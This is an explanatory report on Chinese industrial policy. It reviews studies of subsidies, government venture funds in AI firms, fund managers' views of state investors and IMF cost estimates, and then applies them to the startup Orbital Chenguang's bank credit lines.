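In *Picking winners?* (2023), Branstetter, Li and Ren studied direct subsidies to companies listed on China's stock exchanges. They estimated each company's total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given amount of labor and capital. Their data cover 2007 to 2018 and exclude financial firms.

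Branstetter and colleagues found that less productive companies received more subsidies, and that subsidies appeared to slow productivity growth afterward. Even subsidies for research or new equipment did not raise it. Subsidized companies employed slightly more people, at least for a while. In their summary for VoxChina, the economists suggest that political and social aims may outweigh efficiency when officials hand out subsidies.

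The result about selection is fairly convincing because the companies were already less productive when they got the money. The result about later growth is weaker, because a company in decline may attract a subsidy and then keep declining, which would make the subsidy look worse than it was. The economists call their analysis largely descriptive. *Some doubts about Chinese industrial policy* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, notes that such estimates usually involve questionable assumptions but that these, at least, are not positive.

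### How AI firms did with government venture capital

Share purchases more closely resemble the funding Orbital Chenguang has actually received. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced the investments of 1,863 Chinese government venture funds from 2000 to 2023 in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*. Most of the money passed through other funds, so they followed it through up to four layers to reach operating companies. They found $184 billion invested in 9,623 AI firms.

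They measured each firm's output by counting its software products. The table shows how far firms with each kind of investor were ahead of AI firms with no venture capital.

| Lead over firms without venture capital | Government funds | Private funds |
|---|---|---|
| Software products before the investment | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Software products by the end of 2023 | 7.4 | 17.6 |
| Growth in software products after the investment | 530 percentage points | 410 percentage points |

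Government funds chose firms with weaker track records than private investors did, and those firms then grew faster in percentage terms, partly because they started lower. For example, a firm that goes from one product to six grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from ten to forty grows by only 300 percent but adds six times as many products. Firms with private investors were still well ahead in 2023.

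Beraja and colleagues compared firms founded in the same year and province, and adjusted for age and earlier output. This removes some, but not all, of the difference between the firms that funds chose and the rest, because a fund manager who meets the founders may learn things that do not appear in any database. The economists think government funds are good at learning such things. Firms backed by a government fund from their own region looked no better at first than those backed by one from elsewhere, but ended up with about two more software products. Local officials may have picked better firms or helped them more after investing.

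A count of software products also doesn't measure profit. *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) found that fund management firms with some state ownership reported a typical return of 23 percent a year, compared with 31 percent at private ones. Both results could be true if state-backed funds support useful technology that earns investors less.

### Whether fund managers want state money

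Colonnelli and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids selection bias. In 2019, 688 Chinese fund management firms each rated 20 imaginary investors from 1 to 10. The profiles combined size, location, government ties and other features at random, so investors with government ties did not tend to be larger or based in less attractive places. The firms had a reason to answer honestly because the data company running the survey promised to introduce them to real investors who matched their ratings.

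| Who rated the investor | The investor's government tie | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| All fund managers | Any | −0.11 |
| All fund managers | Central government | −0.33 |
| All fund managers | Provincial government | −0.11 |
| All fund managers | Local government | +0.11, possibly chance |
| Private fund managers | Any | −0.17 |
| Fund managers with some state ownership | Any | +0.02, possibly chance |

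The effect of −0.11 is small against an average rating of about 6.4, but Colonnelli and colleagues calculate that it is equivalent to receiving nearly $70 million less from the investor. The best-performing private managers disliked government money most.

In a second round of surveys, managers gave their reasons. They named political interference in their decisions as the main drawback of state investment and better support from local government as the main attraction, according to *Do China’s Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*, a summary by the Stanford research center SCCEI. That support may explain why they did not mind local government money.

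The experiment gives clearer evidence of what managers prefer than of how state money affects a company. The respondents were larger and more successful than most Chinese fund managers, and they were judging investors in their funds. A startup short of cash may be less selective about its investors.

### What state support costs the whole economy

*Industrial Policy in China*, a 2025 IMF working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, estimates that cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land for favored sectors cost about 4 percent of China's GDP a year, or roughly 5 trillion yuan in 2023. The estimate is based on listed companies' accounts and land records.

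Garcia-Macia and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate how much output China loses because labor and capital end up in the wrong places. Such models assume that, without distortions, another yuan of capital would earn about the same at every firm. Large gaps in these returns suggest that some firms have too much capital and others too little. They found that subsidies tend to make favored firms produce too much, while trade and regulatory barriers hold production down. Together, these policies lower the country's productivity by about 1.2 percent.

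Most of the 4 percent is a transfer, because a subsidy that costs the state 1 million yuan leaves a company 1 million yuan richer. The 1.2 percent, by contrast, is lost output. That estimate depends heavily on the model, since firms can differ in how much their capital earns for reasons unrelated to policy, such as the age of their machines.

BOFIT (2026) reports that the IMF puts the loss at 2 percent of GDP and advises China to halve unwarranted support. That figure probably includes investment that firms forgo because productivity is lower. The Edge Singapore reports that China disputes the IMF's estimates of both the scale of the support and the waste. The IMF says international comparisons are difficult but notes that state aid in the European Union was only about 1.5 percent of GDP in 2022.

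### The arguments for state finance

Supporters of state finance argue that a government can wait longer than private investors for a new technology to pay off. The best evidence for this in these studies comes from Beraja and colleagues, who found that the government invested first in about 71 percent of the AI firms that raised money from both government and private venture funds.

Investors who come in early may not wait long for returns. According to SCCEI's summary, government investors tend to have shorter horizons than private ones because of political incentives. Bank loans don't allow much time for returns either, because repayment has to start soon after a project is ready. The case for patient state finance therefore supports buying Orbital Chenguang's shares more than lending to it.

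Another argument is that new technology has spillovers, or benefits to people other than the company and its investors. If Orbital Chenguang develops a lighter radiator and its competitors copy it, their gain will not appear in Orbital Chenguang's accounts. Estimates based on a company's own productivity or profit can therefore undervalue state support, and the IMF's 1.2 percent does not count technologies that would not exist without that support. But spillovers can be used to justify almost any project unless someone estimates their size.

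Private investors may also treat state investment as a sign that a company is worth backing. Private funds were 21 percentage points more likely to invest in a company after a government fund from its own region had bought shares directly than after an outside government fund had invested through another fund. The difference was 23 points for companies with little software and 14 points for the others. Because direct purchases attracted more private money than indirect ones, Beraja and colleagues conclude that investors were responding to the government's choice of company and not just to its money.

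Colonnelli and colleagues found something similar when they asked 312 investors to rate imaginary fund managers. Respondents rated managers who already had government investors 0.65 points higher, and no other feature raised ratings as much. They may trust the government's judgment, or they may expect permits, contracts and other favors, which would make a company a better investment without improving its technology.

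### The arguments against it

The stimulus loans are strong evidence of misallocation, meaning that money goes to firms that make poorer use of it. The 2009 emergency, when the government wanted banks to lend quickly, does not explain all of it, because Cong and colleagues found that the shift toward state-owned firms did not reverse immediately when the stimulus ended. In the stimulus's defense, VoxChina's *The Dark Side of the Chinese Fiscal Stimulus* acknowledges that China escaped the worldwide recession.

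Duplication is a more direct concern for orbital computing, because several Chinese cities are backing similar constellations. Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, used AI language models to analyze about 3 million government documents. Firms in cities that copied other cities' industrial policies had lower revenue, profit and productivity, according to SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*. Copying may not be the whole cause, since cities with weaker industries or less capable officials may be more likely to copy.

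Some duplication is also useful while nobody knows which design will work, because three teams testing different radiators may learn more than one team would. It becomes wasteful when every city pays for a full-scale version. The IMF's 2026 staff report on China describes overinvestment and weak demand in industries including solar panels, electric cars and batteries. Officials now plan to ban new local subsidies that don't fit national priorities, but the ban may not restrain orbital computing, because space and computing are both national priorities.

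The third concern is what economists call a soft budget, where a company takes more risks and its banks lend more freely if both expect the state to cover losses. Before the stimulus, loans to state-owned firms and to less productive private firms were more likely to go bad than other loans. The gap closed during the stimulus, which Cong and colleagues consider consistent with the government rescuing those firms, though they could not observe any rescues directly. New loans also take time to go bad, and banks can hide trouble by lending struggling firms money to repay old loans.

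Chinese banks reported that 1.5 percent of their loans were nonperforming in the third quarter of 2025, but the IMF warns that leniency toward some struggling borrowers may hide the true quality of loans. This low rate is therefore weak evidence that state-guided lending works.

Critics also point to corruption and waste in China's state-backed semiconductor funds. According to an article in The Wire China, these critics overlook a recent change in strategy, described there as "platform state capitalism". The studies of subsidies and venture funds use data that end in 2018 and 2023, so they could miss a recent improvement. Finding out whether there has been one would take several more years of company results.

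### How far the findings apply to Orbital Chenguang

In their stimulus study, Cong and colleagues found that 95 percent of new loans came from banks that had already lent to the same firm. This could help explain why Orbital Chenguang wanted agreements with so many banks. The company has no known bank loans, and an agreement could start a relationship with a bank even if it brings no money at first. However, the figure is old, and officials now encourage banks to find first-time borrowers.

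The finding that banks prefer state-owned firms is harder to apply to Orbital Chenguang. The survey behind it excluded private manufacturers with annual sales below 5 million yuan, so it would not have included a startup without paying customers. It is also unclear whether Orbital Chenguang counts as a state firm. The finding would become more relevant if banks came to believe that Beijing would rescue the company.

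The results on subsidies apply only in a general way to Orbital Chenguang's credit lines, because subsidies do not have to be repaid and the companies in that study were already listed. They are still a reason not to treat official favor as proof that a company is strong.

The venture capital study is the closest match to Orbital Chenguang's case because it covers young technology firms, and funds backed by Beijing and its districts bought shares in the company directly in May 2026. Mostly private funds had already invested by then, so the May purchase cannot have attracted them in the first place, but Beijing's earlier grant to the institute might have.

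Bank credit could also act as a signal to investors, but a bank gives up almost nothing by signing a letter of intent, so it should be a weaker signal than a share purchase. Orbital Chenguang's share prices offer a rough test. The April buyers agreed on their price by April 4, more than two weeks before the company announced the credit lines, although it may have told them privately. Investors in May and June appear to have paid the same price. If that estimate is right, the announcement of $8.4 billion in credit did not raise the share price over the next two months.

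The fund managers' worries about interference apply less to loans than to shares, because a bank does not vote on a company's strategy, although its loan contract can restrict some decisions. Orbital Chenguang's shareholders include city-backed funds, which are local investors, and the fund managers objected least to local state money.

The IMF's cost estimate would apply only once a bank had lent money, because the subsidy in a cheap loan is the interest the borrower saves. If a lender with no political motive would charge Orbital Chenguang 10 percent and the banks charged 3 percent, borrowing the full 57.7 billion yuan would save the company about 4 billion yuan a year. A first loan of 20 million yuan on the same terms would save it 1.4 million yuan a year.
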